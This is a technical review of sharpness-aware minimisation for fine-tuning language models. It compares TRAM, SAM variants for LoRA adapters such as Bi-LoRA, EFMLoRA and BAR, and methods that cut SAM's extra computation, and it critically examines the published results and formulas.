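| TRPO | 84.9 | 73.0 | 6.17 | 2.36 | 0.45 |
| R3F | 85.5 | 74.5 | 6.22 | 2.56 | 0.40 |
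| MESA | 84.9 | 73.3 | 2.76 | 5.48 | 0.42 |
| TRAM, previous-step | 86.2 | 75.0 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| TRAM, pretrained-model | 85.6 | 74.9 | 0.75 | 1.92 | 0.45 |
| TRAM, noised-input | 86.2 | 75.2 | 0.61 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| TRAM-Fisher | 84.3 | 74.4 | 1.67 | 2.02 | 0.49 |

The standard deviation between seeds was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 points per language, so with 20 seeds the best TRAM variant's 0.7-point lead over R3F is well beyond chance. But the lead is small for the extra computation. R3F gains 1.6 points over Adam and needs about a third more computation than ordinary training, while the best TRAM variant gains 2.3 points and needs 133% more.

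The gain isn't specific to unseen languages either. TRAM produced a better classifier in every language, and its noised-input variant scored 2.3 points above Adam both in English and in the other languages. The gap between English and the rest therefore stayed at 11.0 points.

The sharpness measurements only partly support the idea that flatter minima generalise better. All four TRAM variants reach flatter minima than Adam in English, and the three with a measured $d$ are also flatter on the unseen languages. But SAM, ASAM and Fisher SAM are sharper than Adam on the unseen languages, even though they are more accurate there. R3F has the sharpest minimum in English but the best accuracy of any method outside the TRAM family. Sherborne and colleagues acknowledge that neither sharpness nor similarity follows the same pattern as accuracy.

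The similarity column supports the objection that TRAM does not keep a model near its starting point. The variant that measures distance from the pretrained model ends up about as close to it as Adam does (0.45 against 0.44). The previous-step variant, which does not use the pretrained model after the first step, ends up closest.

KL divergence may not be essential. The noised-input variant averaged 75.0% on the unseen languages when it used maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of the distance between distributions. It averaged 74.1%, hardly better than ASAM, when it used the Euclidean distance between outputs. Changing the measure also changes the size of the radius, so this test can't separate the two effects.

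### Perplexity on unseen text

In the third set of experiments, Sherborne and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on one subject and tested it on ten others. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. One run used Wikipedia articles on society and the social sciences, and another used mathematics papers. They repeated the mathematics run with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

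| Method | Wikipedia, ten unseen subjects | Mathematics papers, ten unseen subjects | Art only | GPT-2 XL, ten unseen subjects | GPT-2 XL, art only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.0 | 30.6 | 35.8 | 19.2 | 22.8 |
| Adam | 26.5 | 27.4 | 44.2 | 19.6 | 30.4 |
| SAM | 26.1 | 26.8 | 45.3 | 19.0 | 29.3 |
| ASAM | 25.9 | 26.8 | 45.6 | 17.9 | 28.0 |
| Fisher SAM | 23.2 | 26.8 | 45.6 | 17.3 | 26.7 |
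| TRPO | 23.3 | 26.9 | 46.0 | 18.9 | 27.9 |
| R3F | 23.3 | 26.9 | 46.0 | 18.9 | 27.9 |
| TRAM, previous-step | 22.5 | 26.2 | 46.8 | 17.2 | 25.2 |
| TRAM, noised-input | 23.2 | 26.6 | 44.9 | 17.2 | 25.3 |

The previous-step variant has the lowest average in all three settings, tied with the noised-input variant on GPT-2 XL. Each figure comes from a single run. The paper reports a difference significant at the 1% level for the smaller model, but no statistical test on one run per method can show how much the result would change with another seed.

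The Wikipedia column is also odd, because TRPO and R3F penalise different things, yet their perplexities agree to one decimal place in every subject, and Fisher SAM's are never more than 0.1 away. All three methods have perplexities about 3 points below Adam's. A TRPO penalty with weight 0.1 on the tiny change made in one step should be far too weak to lower perplexity that much, and on XNLI it raised accuracy on unseen languages by only 0.1 points. Perhaps something else in the set-up differed between these runs and those with Adam, SAM and ASAM. Until someone repeats the experiment, the comparison with Fisher SAM (22.5 against 23.2) is safer to rely on than the one with Adam (22.5 against 26.5).

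No method prevented damage on distant subjects. After fine-tuning on mathematics, every version of the small model was worse on art and philosophy than the untuned one. The previous-step variant learned the most mathematics, with a perplexity of 9.6 against Adam's 11.4, but it was the worst of all on art and worse than Adam on philosophy (43.3 against 41.9). The noised-input variant balanced these results better, matching Fisher SAM's 10.4 on mathematics and losing slightly less on art.

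With GPT-2 XL, the ordering on art reversed and TRAM did the least damage, though its perplexity on art still rose from 22.8 to 25.2. Fisher SAM had lower perplexity than TRAM on mathematics itself (7.8 against 8.3) and the lowest perplexity in seven of the eleven subjects. The two methods' averages, 17.3 and 17.2, did not differ significantly.

An obvious alternative to TRAM is to run ASAM on a loss that already contains a trust-region penalty. On text, ASAM with the TRPO penalty averaged 27.0 on the unseen Wikipedia subjects and 30.2 after training on mathematics, both worse than Adam, ASAM alone or TRPO alone. Sherborne and colleagues describe such combinations as worse than Adam on both tasks, but this isn't true of their XNLI results. The combination scored 74.1% on unseen languages, compared with 72.9% for Adam, 73.0% for TRPO and 74.0% for ASAM, so adding the penalty to ASAM made almost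 no difference on that task.

### Later work

No independent replication or direct successor of TRAM seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In September 2026, Jamoussi and Kountouris described the relationship between divergence penalties and SAM as "largely unexplored" and did not cite TRAM. Their analysis shows that the two methods penalise similar curvature near a minimum, at least when the loss is cross-entropy and the Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian well. Their experiments perturb only the inputs, by masking 2% of the features, so they don't test whether a divergence works well as SAM's radius.

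The most similar method is Functional SAM, from 2025, which also tries to act on the function a model computes. *Avoiding Spurious Sharpness Minimization Broadens Applicability of SAM* reports that SAM often makes language models worse because it mainly regularises the statistics of their logits, the raw scores behind the output probabilities. Functional SAM changes which part of the sharpness gradient the update uses but does not change the radius.

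Research on trust regions for fine-tuning has returned to limiting the update itself. Zhu and colleagues do this by clipping, while *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) trains normally on tokens whose probability under the model is at or above a threshold and restrains the gradient on the rest. These methods need no perturbation, so they avoid SAM's second backward pass. They still face a trade-off between staying close to the starting model and learning the new task, since *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that a KL penalty towards the starting model also limits learning of the new task.

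R3F needs less compute than TRAM, so it makes sense to try it first, and any test of TRAM should include it as a baseline. Logging $d$ during the run will show whether the radius is large enough to matter. The published results cover only full fine-tuning. Sherborne and colleagues left out adapters and low-rank methods so that extra trainable weights would not affect the comparison between optimisers.

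## Applying the method to low-rank adapters

The TRAM experiments trained every weight of the model. Many people fine-tune large models with LoRA instead, because it needs much less memory. The small addition that LoRA trains for each frozen matrix $W_0$ is a product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

If $W_0$ is $p\times q$, then $B$ is $p\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times q$, where the rank $r$ is small. LoRA also multiplies $BA$ by a fixed constant, which the formulas here omit. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536.

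Anyone who combines SAM with LoRA has to decide which weights to perturb in the ascent step. Perturbing the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ is simplest, but the model computes with the merged weight matrix $W$, and small changes to $A$ and $B$ produce only a few of the possible small changes to $W$.

### Directions an adapter perturbation can reach

Moving $B$ by $\delta_B$ and $A$ by $\delta_A$ changes the full matrix by

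$$(B+\delta_B)(A+\delta_A)-BA=\delta_BA+B\delta_A+\delta_B\delta_A .$$

Every row of $\delta_BA$ is a combination of the rows of $A$, and every column of $B\delta_A$ is a combination of the columns of $B$. The last term, $\delta_B\delta_A$, has neither restriction, but it is a product of two small perturbations. When Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-LoRA*, fine-tuned a T5 model on the grammaticality task CoLA, the norm of the last term was more than 10,000 times smaller than that of the first two. For the 4096 × 4096 matrix, the first two terms together span 65,472 independent directions, or 0.4% of the total.

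Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$. By the chain rule, the gradient is $GA^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G$ for $A$. SAM moves both factors along these gradients, with a combined length of $\rho$, so to first order $W$ changes by

$$\frac{\rho}{N}\left(GA^\top A+BB^\top G\right),\qquad N=\sqrt{\|GA^\top\|^2+\|B^\top G\|^2}.$$

LoRA normally starts with $B=0$ and random $A$, so that the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. At this point the gradient with respect to $A$ is zero, so SAM perturbs only $B$, and the resulting change in $W$ lies entirely in the row space of the random matrix $A$.

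Suppose a 2 × 2 weight matrix has a rank-1 adapter with $A=(1,\,0)$ and $B=0$. The gradient $G$ has first row $(1,\,10)$ and second row zero, and the perturbation radius is 0.05. Perturbing the full matrix would mostly change the second entry of the first row and raise the loss by about 0.50. The adapter can only change the first column, so perturbing it raises the loss by 0.05.

The size of the change in $W$ also depends on how the adapter is scaled, so the rescaling problem arises within a single adapter too. Setting $A=(2,\,0)$ leaves the model the same because $B$ is zero, but the same radius now changes $W$ by 0.1 instead of 0.05.

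The second gradient pass uses $\delta_B$ in place of zero, so $A$ gets a nonzero gradient, $(0.05,\,0.5)$. Descending along it turns $A$ in a direction that would reduce the loss if $B$ were positive, but the same step makes $B$ negative. $A$ keeps moving in the wrong direction until $B$ is larger in magnitude than its perturbation, which probably takes only a few steps.

### SAM on the adapter alone

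Applying SAM to $A$ and $B$ needs no new algorithm. The code saves and restores only the adapter, so the extra memory is small, but each step still needs two gradient computations.

Liu and colleagues object that applying SAM to the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ flattens the loss only in the directions the adapter can reach. They found that both matrices come close to their final directions early in training, so the set of reachable perturbations stays nearly fixed for the rest of the run. They also moved the weights of trained T5 models along the gradient and scored the models on CoLA. All the models scored about 61 before being moved. A move of length 2.5 in the adapter weights lowered the score to 42.1 for LoRA and 52.1 for LoRA with SAM. A move of length 1.0 in the full weights lowered it to 44.4 and 45.7, so SAM's advantage nearly disappeared. These moves are at least twenty times longer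 than the radii used in training, so they provide little evidence about the loss in the immediate neighbourhood.

It is less clear that flatness in the full weights is what matters. The usual argument is that users merge $BA$ into $W_0$ before deploying the model, but merging leaves the effective weights unchanged apart from rounding. Training fits only the adapter, and a generalisation bound can treat the adapter weights as the only parameters. The benefit of full-weight flatness is therefore a hypothesis that needs to be tested using held-out scores.

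### Perturbing the full matrix with noise or a second adapter

Flat-LoRA (2025) replaces the ascent step with random noise on the full weights. Each step adds noise to $W_0+BA$, computes one gradient there, removes the noise and updates $A$ and $B$. The noise can move the full weights in any direction, and choosing it doesn't require a first gradient. Using random noise also changes the objective from the largest rise in loss to the average rise. The noise matrix is as large as $W$, but code can generate it layer by layer from a stored random seed.

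Bi-LoRA keeps the search for a bad direction, but gives the job to a second adapter:

$$W=W_0+B_1A_1+B_2A_2.$$

The first adapter learns the task and the second holds the perturbation. One step runs as follows:

1. Compute the loss on a batch with both adapters in place, and backpropagate once.
2. Update $A_1$ and $B_1$ to lower the loss.
3. Update $A_2$ and $B_2$ to raise it, using the same backward pass.
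4. Add up the squared norms of the products $B_2A_2$ over all layers. If the square root of the total exceeds $\rho$, shrink the second adapters until it equals $\rho$.

After training, the user discards the second adapter, so the final model is an ordinary LoRA model.

The saving comes from using an old perturbation, $B_2A_2$, which has built up over earlier batches, whereas SAM computes its perturbation on the current batch. Liu and colleagues argue that the worst direction changes slowly during LoRA training, so a small correction at each step is enough. Using an accumulated perturbation seems at odds with the finding that SAM works better when each perturbation comes from a small group of examples, because the accumulated one reflects many batches.

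The second adapter is still low-rank, but its directions don't depend on those of the first. The second adapter settled only in the last fifth of training in the T5 runs. The Bi-LoRA model still scored 49.0 after the move of length 1.0 in the full weights.

Liu and colleagues also show what Bi-LoRA would minimise if the second adapter always found the worst perturbation. They give the penalty as $\rho$ times the sum of the $r$ largest singular values of $G$. With their limit on the perturbation's norm, it should be

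$$\rho\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2}.$$

If the gradient $G$ has singular values 3 and 4, a perturbation of length $\rho$ can raise the linearised loss by at most $5\rho$, but their formula gives $7\rho$. The corrected penalty equals SAM's usual $\rho\|G\|$ when the rank is high enough.

An ablation on Llama 3.1-8B suggests that Bi-LoRA benefits more from the ascent than from the extra weights. Averaged over four benchmarks, plain LoRA scored 49.8, two adapters that both lowered the loss scored 49.9, and Bi-LoRA scored 51.2. Without the norm limit, Bi-LoRA's average fell to 47.7. The rank of the second adapter mattered up to about 8.

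### Reusing the previous perturbation

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, try to recover the full-weight perturbation from the adapter's gradients. Their slower method is FMLoRA and their faster one is EFMLoRA, which an earlier version of the paper called EFlat-LoRA. (Their appendix also calls FMLoRA "Flat-LoRA", although it is unrelated to the noise method.)

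FMLoRA starts from the gradient for $B$, which is $GA^\top$. Multiplying it by the pseudo-inverse of $A^\top$ gives $GP_A$, where $P_A$ projects onto the row space of $A$. The gradient for $A$ similarly gives $P_BG$, where $P_B$ projects onto the column space of $B$. FMLoRA averages these two estimates of $G$ and scales the result to length $\rho$ to get $E$. It then perturbs $B$ by $EA^+$, where $A^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $A$, and leaves $A$ unchanged.

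The resulting change in $W$ is $EA^+A=EP_A$, which lies entirely in the row space of $A$. It therefore does not in general preserve the maximum loss of the full-space perturbation, although Deng and colleagues say it does. FMLoRA reaches about half as many directions as SAM applied to both factors. It does fix the scaling problem. In the 2 × 2 example, it changes $W$ by 0.05 whether $A$ is $(1,\,0)$ or $(2,\,0)$. The printed formula also multiplies $E$ by the sign of each gradient entry. Taken literally, this would make every entry positive, so an implementation should omit that factor.

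FMLoRA needs two gradients per step. EFMLoRA needs only one, because it perturbs $B$ in advance:

1. Compute the gradient on a new batch with the stored perturbation already added to $B$.
2. Use that gradient to work out a new perturbation.
3. Restore $B$ and let the base optimiser update both factors with the same gradient.
4. Blend the new perturbation with the stored one, and add the result to $B$ for the next step.

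Deng and colleagues keep a running average of the perturbations, but they give the newest one a weight of 0.95 or 0.99, so each batch effectively uses the perturbation from the previous batch. In standard SAM, using another batch's perturbation would be a bug.

They prove a bound on the difference between sharpness measured with the stored perturbation and sharpness measured with SAM's own, and conclude that the difference shrinks during training. But the bound levels off at a constant. The measured difference did shrink on six tasks, but the perturbation radius also decreased during training, which would by itself shrink both sharpness values.

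### Balance between the two factors

A different approach starts from what SAM does to $A$ and $B$ over time. In *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems*, Li, Zhang and He (2024) define the balancedness of a product as

$$Q=\tfrac12\left(\|B\|^2-\|A\|^2\right).$$

Under gradient descent with very small steps, $Q$ never changes, because the squared lengths of the two factors always change at the same rate. An adapter that starts with $B=0$ therefore keeps its initial imbalance. Under SAM with a small radius,

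$$\frac{dQ}{dt}\approx\rho\,\frac{\|GA^\top\|^2-\|B^\top G\|^2}{N}.$$

If $A$ has a much larger norm than $B$, the gradient $GA^\top$ for $B$ is usually larger than the gradient for $A$. $Q$ then rises and the factors become more equal. The simplest case is the two-weight network with output $ab$. At $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, the gradient for $b$ is a hundred times the gradient for $a$, and SAM drifts towards $a=b=1$.

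Noisy examples produce larger gradients, so they push harder towards balance. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why SAM does well on unusual data. They also argue that balance makes training easier, because the bound on gradient noise is lowest when the factors have equal length for a given product. For adapters, unlike the two-weight network, the theory shows only that SAM keeps the imbalance small, and the effect can weaken as the number of layers grows because all layers share one radius. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, so it does not preserve $Q$ even without SAM.

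Their other method, balancedness-aware regularisation (BAR), needs less computation than SAM and rebalances the factors directly. With regularisation strength $\alpha$ and learning rate $\eta$, it multiplies one factor by $1+\alpha\eta$ and the other by $1-\alpha\eta$ before each ordinary update. The nBAR version lengthens the factor with the larger gradient, as SAM would, while oBAR lengthens the shorter factor.

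With $\alpha=1$ and $\eta=0.0005$, a BAR adjustment multiplies $BA$ by 0.99999975. This leaves the model almost unchanged but shifts the relative sizes of $B$ and $A$. The shift affects later steps, because the effect of updating $B$ depends on the size of $A$, and vice versa. BAR may therefore work partly like a change in the two factors' learning rates. Li and colleagues did not compare BAR with tuning those rates separately, which would be a useful test.

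### Memory and time

These measurements come from the papers that proposed each method, except for the noise figures. Those are Liu and colleagues' timings of a simple baseline that adds Gaussian noise to all weights, and they indicate roughly how much time Flat-LoRA's noise adds.

| Method | Model | Memory, LoRA → method | Time relative to LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM on the adapter | Llama 3.1-8B | 23.7 → 24.0 GB | 2.15 |
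| Noise on full weights | Llama 2-7B | Depends on how code stores the noise | 1.14–1.18 |
| Bi-LoRA | Llama 3.1-8B | 23.7 → 24.3 GB | 1.09 |
| FMLoRA | GPT-2 medium | 23.6 → 24.0 GB | 2.12 |
| EFMLoRA | GPT-2 medium | 23.6 → 24.0 GB | 1.12 |
| BAR | RoBERTa-large | No extra copy of the weights | 1.39 |
| BAR | OPT-1.3B | No extra copy of the weights | 1.04 |

Li and colleagues advertise BAR as saving 95% of SAM's extra computation. That figure comes from OPT-1.3B, where they ran SAM in 32-bit precision and BAR in 16-bit, because SAM's gradients underflowed in 16 bits. Much of the saving therefore comes from the difference in precision. On RoBERTa-large the saving was 74%.

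### Prefixes, prompts and multimodal models

Some adapters contain no product of trained matrices. Prefix tuning trains vectors that the model places before the keys and values in every attention layer, and prompt tuning trains vectors only at the input. SAM can perturb these vectors directly.

*5% > 100%* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) proposed perturbing only part of the adapter, whatever its type. Its method, FlatPO, computes the gradient for all trainable weights, keeps the 5% of entries with the largest absolute values, and rescales the resulting vector to length $\rho$. The rest of the step is ordinary SAM.

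They call these entries the sharp dimensions, but a large gradient means a steep slope, not necessarily high curvature. For the loss $\tfrac12(10a^2+b^2)$ at $(0.05,\,1)$, the gradient is $(0.5,\,1)$, so FlatPO would select $b$ first, although the loss is ten times as curved along $a$. The top 5% also accounted for over 60% of the total gradient magnitude in their runs, so FlatPO's perturbation points in much the same direction as SAM's.

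The multimodal tests fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which takes both images and text, on eight tasks. These are the averages over the seven question-answering tasks:

| Adapter | Adam | SAM | FlatPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74.7 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| Prefix tuning | 72.3 | 73.5 | 75.1 |

On the eighth task, image captioning, LoRA scored 101.4 with Adam, 104.8 with SAM and 108.6 with FlatPO. FlatPO also came first in all 36 language comparisons, which covered three models, three kinds of adapter and four tasks. The language models' default LoRA rank appears to have been 8.

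Winning every comparison is unlikely to be the result of lucky seeds, but it could be the result of a badly tuned baseline, and the paper describes no learning-rate search. It reports repeated runs, with three seeds, for only a few comparisons. The reported speed is also hard to explain. FlatPO processed 22% to 33% more examples per second than SAM, even though its algorithm computes the same two gradients and also has to rank the entries.

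### Whether the gains exceed the noise

Liu and colleagues ran the widest comparison, using rank-8 adapters and three runs per method. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B separately on mathematics, coding and dialogue, and trained the other two models to follow instructions. For those two models, they averaged scores over four benchmarks.

| Method | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Dialogue (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Llama 3.1-8B average | Qwen2.5-14B average |
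|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 58.2 | 24.8 | 5.92 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| SAM on the adapter | 59.2 | 26.6 | 5.97 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Gaussian noise on full weights | 59.4 | 26.3 | 6.01 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Flat-LoRA | 59.4 | 26.7 | 5.98 | 50.6 | 66.0 |
| nBAR | 59.7 | 26.5 | 6.10 | 50.5 | 66.0 |
| Bi-LoRA | 60.3 | 27.2 | 6.26 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

On Llama 2-7B, Bi-LoRA's leads over LoRA are about three to five times the standard error of the difference, so seed variation alone is unlikely to explain them. On Llama 3.1-8B, no single benchmark shows a lead that clear. Bi-LoRA's leads over SAM on the adapter are smaller, at 1.9 standard errors in mathematics and 1.1 in coding. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so even the 2.4-point coding gain over LoRA amounts to about four more solved problems.

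Adding simple noise to the full weights worked about as well as applying SAM to the adapter and took roughly half the time. The comparison with Flat-LoRA is less reliable, because Liu and colleagues say they took Flat-LoRA's results from its original paper.

The Bi-LoRA paper searched five learning rates for LoRA and its variants and applied the same training settings to every method. This is the fairest treatment of plain LoRA in these papers. Bi-LoRA still had an extra setting to tune, its radius. Across four radii, its GSM8K accuracy ranged from 58.8% to 60.7%, but even the lowest result was above LoRA's average.

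The gains were smaller on smaller models. With T5-base, Bi-LoRA averaged 84.8 on five tasks from the GLUE language-understanding collection, compared with 84.3 for LoRA and 84.5 for SAM applied to the adapter. Adding Bi-LoRA to three improved versions of LoRA raised their average scores on two tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

The image result is weaker. Liu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters to fine-tune the image generator SDXL on 23 icons. A score for how well images matched their prompts rose from 32.4 to 33.1, each with an uncertainty of about 0.4. The test did not include SAM on the adapter, so it cannot show whether the second adapter was needed.

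EFMLoRA's main result is a GLUE average of 89.4 with RoBERTa-large, compared with 88.4 for LoRA and 88.9 for full fine-tuning. Before rounding, the gaps are 0.9 and 0.4 points rather than the reported 1.0 and 0.5. The adapters had rank 8, and EFMLoRA's scores are averages of three runs. More than four fifths of the gain over LoRA comes from three small datasets. CoLA contributed the most, with its score rising from 64.8 to 68.0. That is more than twice the standard deviation between seeds, so the gain is probably not just chance. Most of the lead over full fine-tuning comes from RTE, where EFMLoRA's 2.7-point advantage amounts to seven or eight test examples.

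A bigger concern is that Deng and colleagues took these baseline scores from other papers. The LoRA scores came from Li and colleagues, who had left out runs in which LoRA failed on certain seeds, and the full fine-tuning scores came from the original LoRA paper. In a separate test with 512 training examples per class, EFMLoRA averaged 82.3 against a copied LoRA score of 80.0. Li and colleagues had chosen LoRA's learning rate from 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0005, while Deng and colleagues chose EFMLoRA's from 0.00005 and 0.0001. A rate of 0.00005 might have helped plain LoRA too.

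The gains with Qwen-VL-Chat, which answers questions about images, depend on choosing the radius separately for each task. The adapters had rank 128. The paper does not report how much the results vary between seeds.

| Method | ScienceQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 90.1 | 50.7 |
| EFMLoRA, radius 0.05 | 90.0 | 51.7 |
| EFMLoRA, radius 0.1 | 90.0 | 50.6 |
| EFMLoRA, radius 0.2 | 91.6 | 51.0 |
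| EFMLoRA, radius 0.6 | 89.6 | 50.0 |

EFMLoRA's reported gains are 1.5 points on ScienceQA, with a radius of 0.2, and 1.0 point on VizWiz, with a radius of 0.05. Five of the eight EFMLoRA scores are below LoRA's. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, EFMLoRA raised accuracy on satellite photographs from 72.3% to 78.3% with one training image per class. With 16 images per class, it scored below LoRA on three of five datasets.

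BAR's gains are similar in size and uncertainty. With rank-8 adapters and 1,000 training examples, nBAR raised OPT-1.3B's average over six tasks from 77.6 to 79.2, compared with 78.4 for SAM. Three quarters of that gain came from CB, a sentence-inference task with only 56 test examples, where the standard deviation between runs was about 4 points. On all eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-large, nBAR gained half a point over LoRA with published training settings.

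### Choosing a method

SAM on the adapter, Bi-LoRA and EFMLoRA each added less than 0.7 GB of memory in the published measurements, so training time matters more when choosing between them. SAM on the adapter takes as long as two LoRA runs, and it is often better to use that time for a second LoRA run with a different learning rate. It therefore makes sense to tune LoRA's learning rate first, and to tune each method's learning rate separately when comparing methods.

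Bi-LoRA is the best first choice if about 10% more time is acceptable, because it has the strongest results against a baseline trained under the same settings. An auxiliary rank of 8 is a reasonable start. Bi-LoRA also suits models whose frozen weights are stored in 4 bits, because the perturbation sits in a separate adapter. With 4-bit weights, it scored 59.3% on GSM8K, compared with 57.8% for LoRA and 57.9% for SAM on the adapter.

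BAR is worth trying when even a second adapter is too much trouble, since it only adds a rescaling of $A$ and $B$ before each update. Gaussian noise on the full weights takes little compute and can serve as a control for any of these methods. If it does as well as Bi-LoRA on a given task, searching for a direction that raises the loss is not worthwhile there. EFMLoRA is harder to recommend until someone compares it with Bi-LoRA and a freshly tuned LoRA baseline. For prefix or prompt tuning, ordinary SAM on the trainable vectors is the method to try first, and FlatPO is a small change to test afterwards.

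## Reducing the extra computation

With an adapter, SAM needs almost no extra memory, and its only significant overhead is computing the second gradient. In full fine-tuning, the code also has to save and restore every weight of the model.

### The cost of plain SAM

As in the comparison with TRAM, a SAM update takes 6 units of work and an ordinary update takes 3, where one unit is a forward pass. A backward pass counts as two units because it does two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the gradient of the layer's weights and one for the gradient of its input, which the layers below need. Ni, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *K-SAM*, timed a residual network at 57 milliseconds for a forward pass and 190 for a forward and backward pass together, so the backward pass took 2.3 times as long as the forward pass.

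For a model with 7 billion weights, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and a backward pass takes about four. An ordinary update uses one of each, or about 42 billion operations per token. A SAM update uses two of each, or about 84 billion. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take about 2.9 hours without SAM and 5.8 hours with it. These estimates leave out the part of attention that grows with text length.

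If every number takes 32 bits and the base optimiser is AdamW, the memory is:

| Stored quantity | Size for 7 billion weights |
|---|---|
| Weights | 28 GB |
| Gradient | 28 GB |
| AdamW's two running averages | 56 GB |
| **Total without SAM** | **112 GB** |
| SAM's saved copy of the weights | 28 GB |
| **Total with SAM** | **140 GB** |

The second gradient can overwrite the first, so it needs no extra memory. Mixed-precision training also needs 112 GB, for 16-bit working weights and gradients (14 GB each), 32-bit master weights (28 GB) and the same averages. With this setup, SAM can perturb only the working weights and then rebuild them from the master weights, which saves the extra 28 GB. However, rounding to 16 bits can erase much of the perturbation.

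These totals exclude activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. SAM doesn't double the memory for activations, because those from the first pass are no longer needed when the second begins. In small models, activations take up most of the memory. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports peak memory use of 8.6 GB with AdamW and 8.5 GB with SAM for DeiT-Small, a vision transformer with 22 million weights.

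### Fewer examples

The simplest way to reduce the extra computation is to compute the perturbation from only part of the batch. If this step uses a quarter of the examples, the first gradient takes a quarter of the usual work, and each update should take 25% longer than in ordinary training. Bahri and colleagues measured an increase of about 25% in wall-clock time when they fine-tuned T5 this way. They took the idea from Brock and colleagues, who had suggested using about a fifth of the batch.

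Computing the ascent step on a quarter of the batch produces a single perturbation, which is then applied to every example. This gives up the separate perturbations for small groups of examples that seem to help SAM generalise, a loss that Bahri and colleagues accepted for speed. They used 32 examples from each batch of 128 for the ascent step. A quarter of a batch of 16 is only four examples, which give a much noisier estimate of the uphill direction. Every device also needs at least one example, so the saving shrinks when a batch is spread thinly over many devices. The method is easy to implement with gradient accumulation, because the code can run the ascent step on, for example, two of eight micro-batches.

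Bahri and colleagues report little loss in quality but give no figures. Ni and colleagues tested the same shortcut on a small residual network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, SGD scored 96.29%, SAM 96.69% and SAM with a random quarter of the batch 96.59%. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 79.08%, 80.08% and 79.53%, so the shortcut kept about half of SAM's gain.

K-SAM, their own method, saves on both steps by using only the examples with the highest loss:

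1. Run the whole batch forward without storing activations, and rank the examples by loss.
2. Compute the perturbation from the top eighth.
3. Compute the gradient for the update from the top half.

By the count above, this takes 2.9 units, slightly less than ordinary training. High-loss examples have larger gradients, so they dominate the average gradient. In the ascent step, the gradient from the 16 highest-loss examples matched the direction of the full batch's gradient about as well as the gradient from 64 random examples.

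K-SAM's training time on the two CIFAR datasets ranged from 8% less than SGD's to 14% more. These timings are rough, since SGD took 1.07 hours on CIFAR-10 and 1.28 on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number of images of the same size. A wide residual network on CIFAR-100 scored 82.05% with SGD, 84.16% with SAM and 84.01% with K-SAM, but on the smaller network K-SAM kept only 0.16 points of SAM's one-point gain. On ImageNet, K-SAM scored 75.37% with subsets of an eighth and a half of the batch, below SGD's 75.98%. Larger subsets raised its score to 77.08%, close to SAM's 77.19%, in about 65% of SAM's time.

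In fine-tuning, SAM produced little gain for K-SAM to preserve. BERT-base averaged 83.51 on eight GLUE tasks with the base optimiser, 83.18 with SAM and 83.15 with K-SAM. The drop comes from one small dataset, RTE, without which the averages are 85.12, 85.37 and 85.38. Ni and colleagues give no timings for these runs. Mislabelled examples often have the highest loss, so on a dataset with wrong labels K-SAM would train on them more than on the rest.

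Efficient SAM (ESAM) also selects examples, but only for the descent step. It perturbs a random part of the weights, then backpropagates through the examples whose loss rose most. Finding those examples requires a full forward pass at the perturbed weights, and the ascent step still uses the whole batch. In the same image tests, ESAM took 24% to 76% longer than SGD.

### Fewer weights

In *Improving Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Fisher Mask for Better Generalization on Language Models*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022) perturb only a tenth of the weights in the ascent step. Every 100 steps, their method squares the gradients on a sample of the data to get a rough estimate of the Fisher matrix's diagonal, then selects the weights with the largest values.

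This saves no time because the marked weights are scattered through every matrix. GPUs multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once, so the code computes both full gradients and discards most of the first. Zhong and colleagues report no actual speed-up but hope that future hardware will provide one. For now, each update takes slightly longer than in plain SAM because the mask requires extra gradients.

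The method may still be worth having for its accuracy. These are averages over eight language-understanding tasks, with five seeds each:

| Model | Adam | SAM | SAM with Fisher mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 79.35 | 79.85 | 81.19 |
| ELECTRA-large | 85.68 | 85.61 | 87.59 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 86.49 | 86.50 | 87.51 |
| RoBERTa-large | 85.15 | 85.89 | 86.56 |

Several of the tasks have very small datasets, and the paper gives no standard deviations. With ELECTRA, SAM lowered the CoLA score by five points and the mask restored it, which looks more like a correction of one bad SAM run than a general advantage.

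### Fewer layers

A GPU can skip work if the code leaves out whole layers. Sparse Layer SAM (SL-SAM), the method of Cheng and colleagues, selects about a fifth of the layers at each step, perturbs only those and updates only those. ("Layer" here means a block of parameters, of which DeiT-Small has 200.)

Selecting the layers with the largest gradients would require computing all the gradients first. SL-SAM instead treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player learns which slot machines pay best by trying them. Each layer $l$ has a probability $p_l$ of selection, and the probabilities add up to the desired number of layers. After the first gradient, every selected layer gets a provisional value

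$$u_l=p_l\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha}{p_l}\left[\frac{G^2}{p_{\min}^2}-\frac{\|g_l\|^2}{p_l^2}\right]\right),$$

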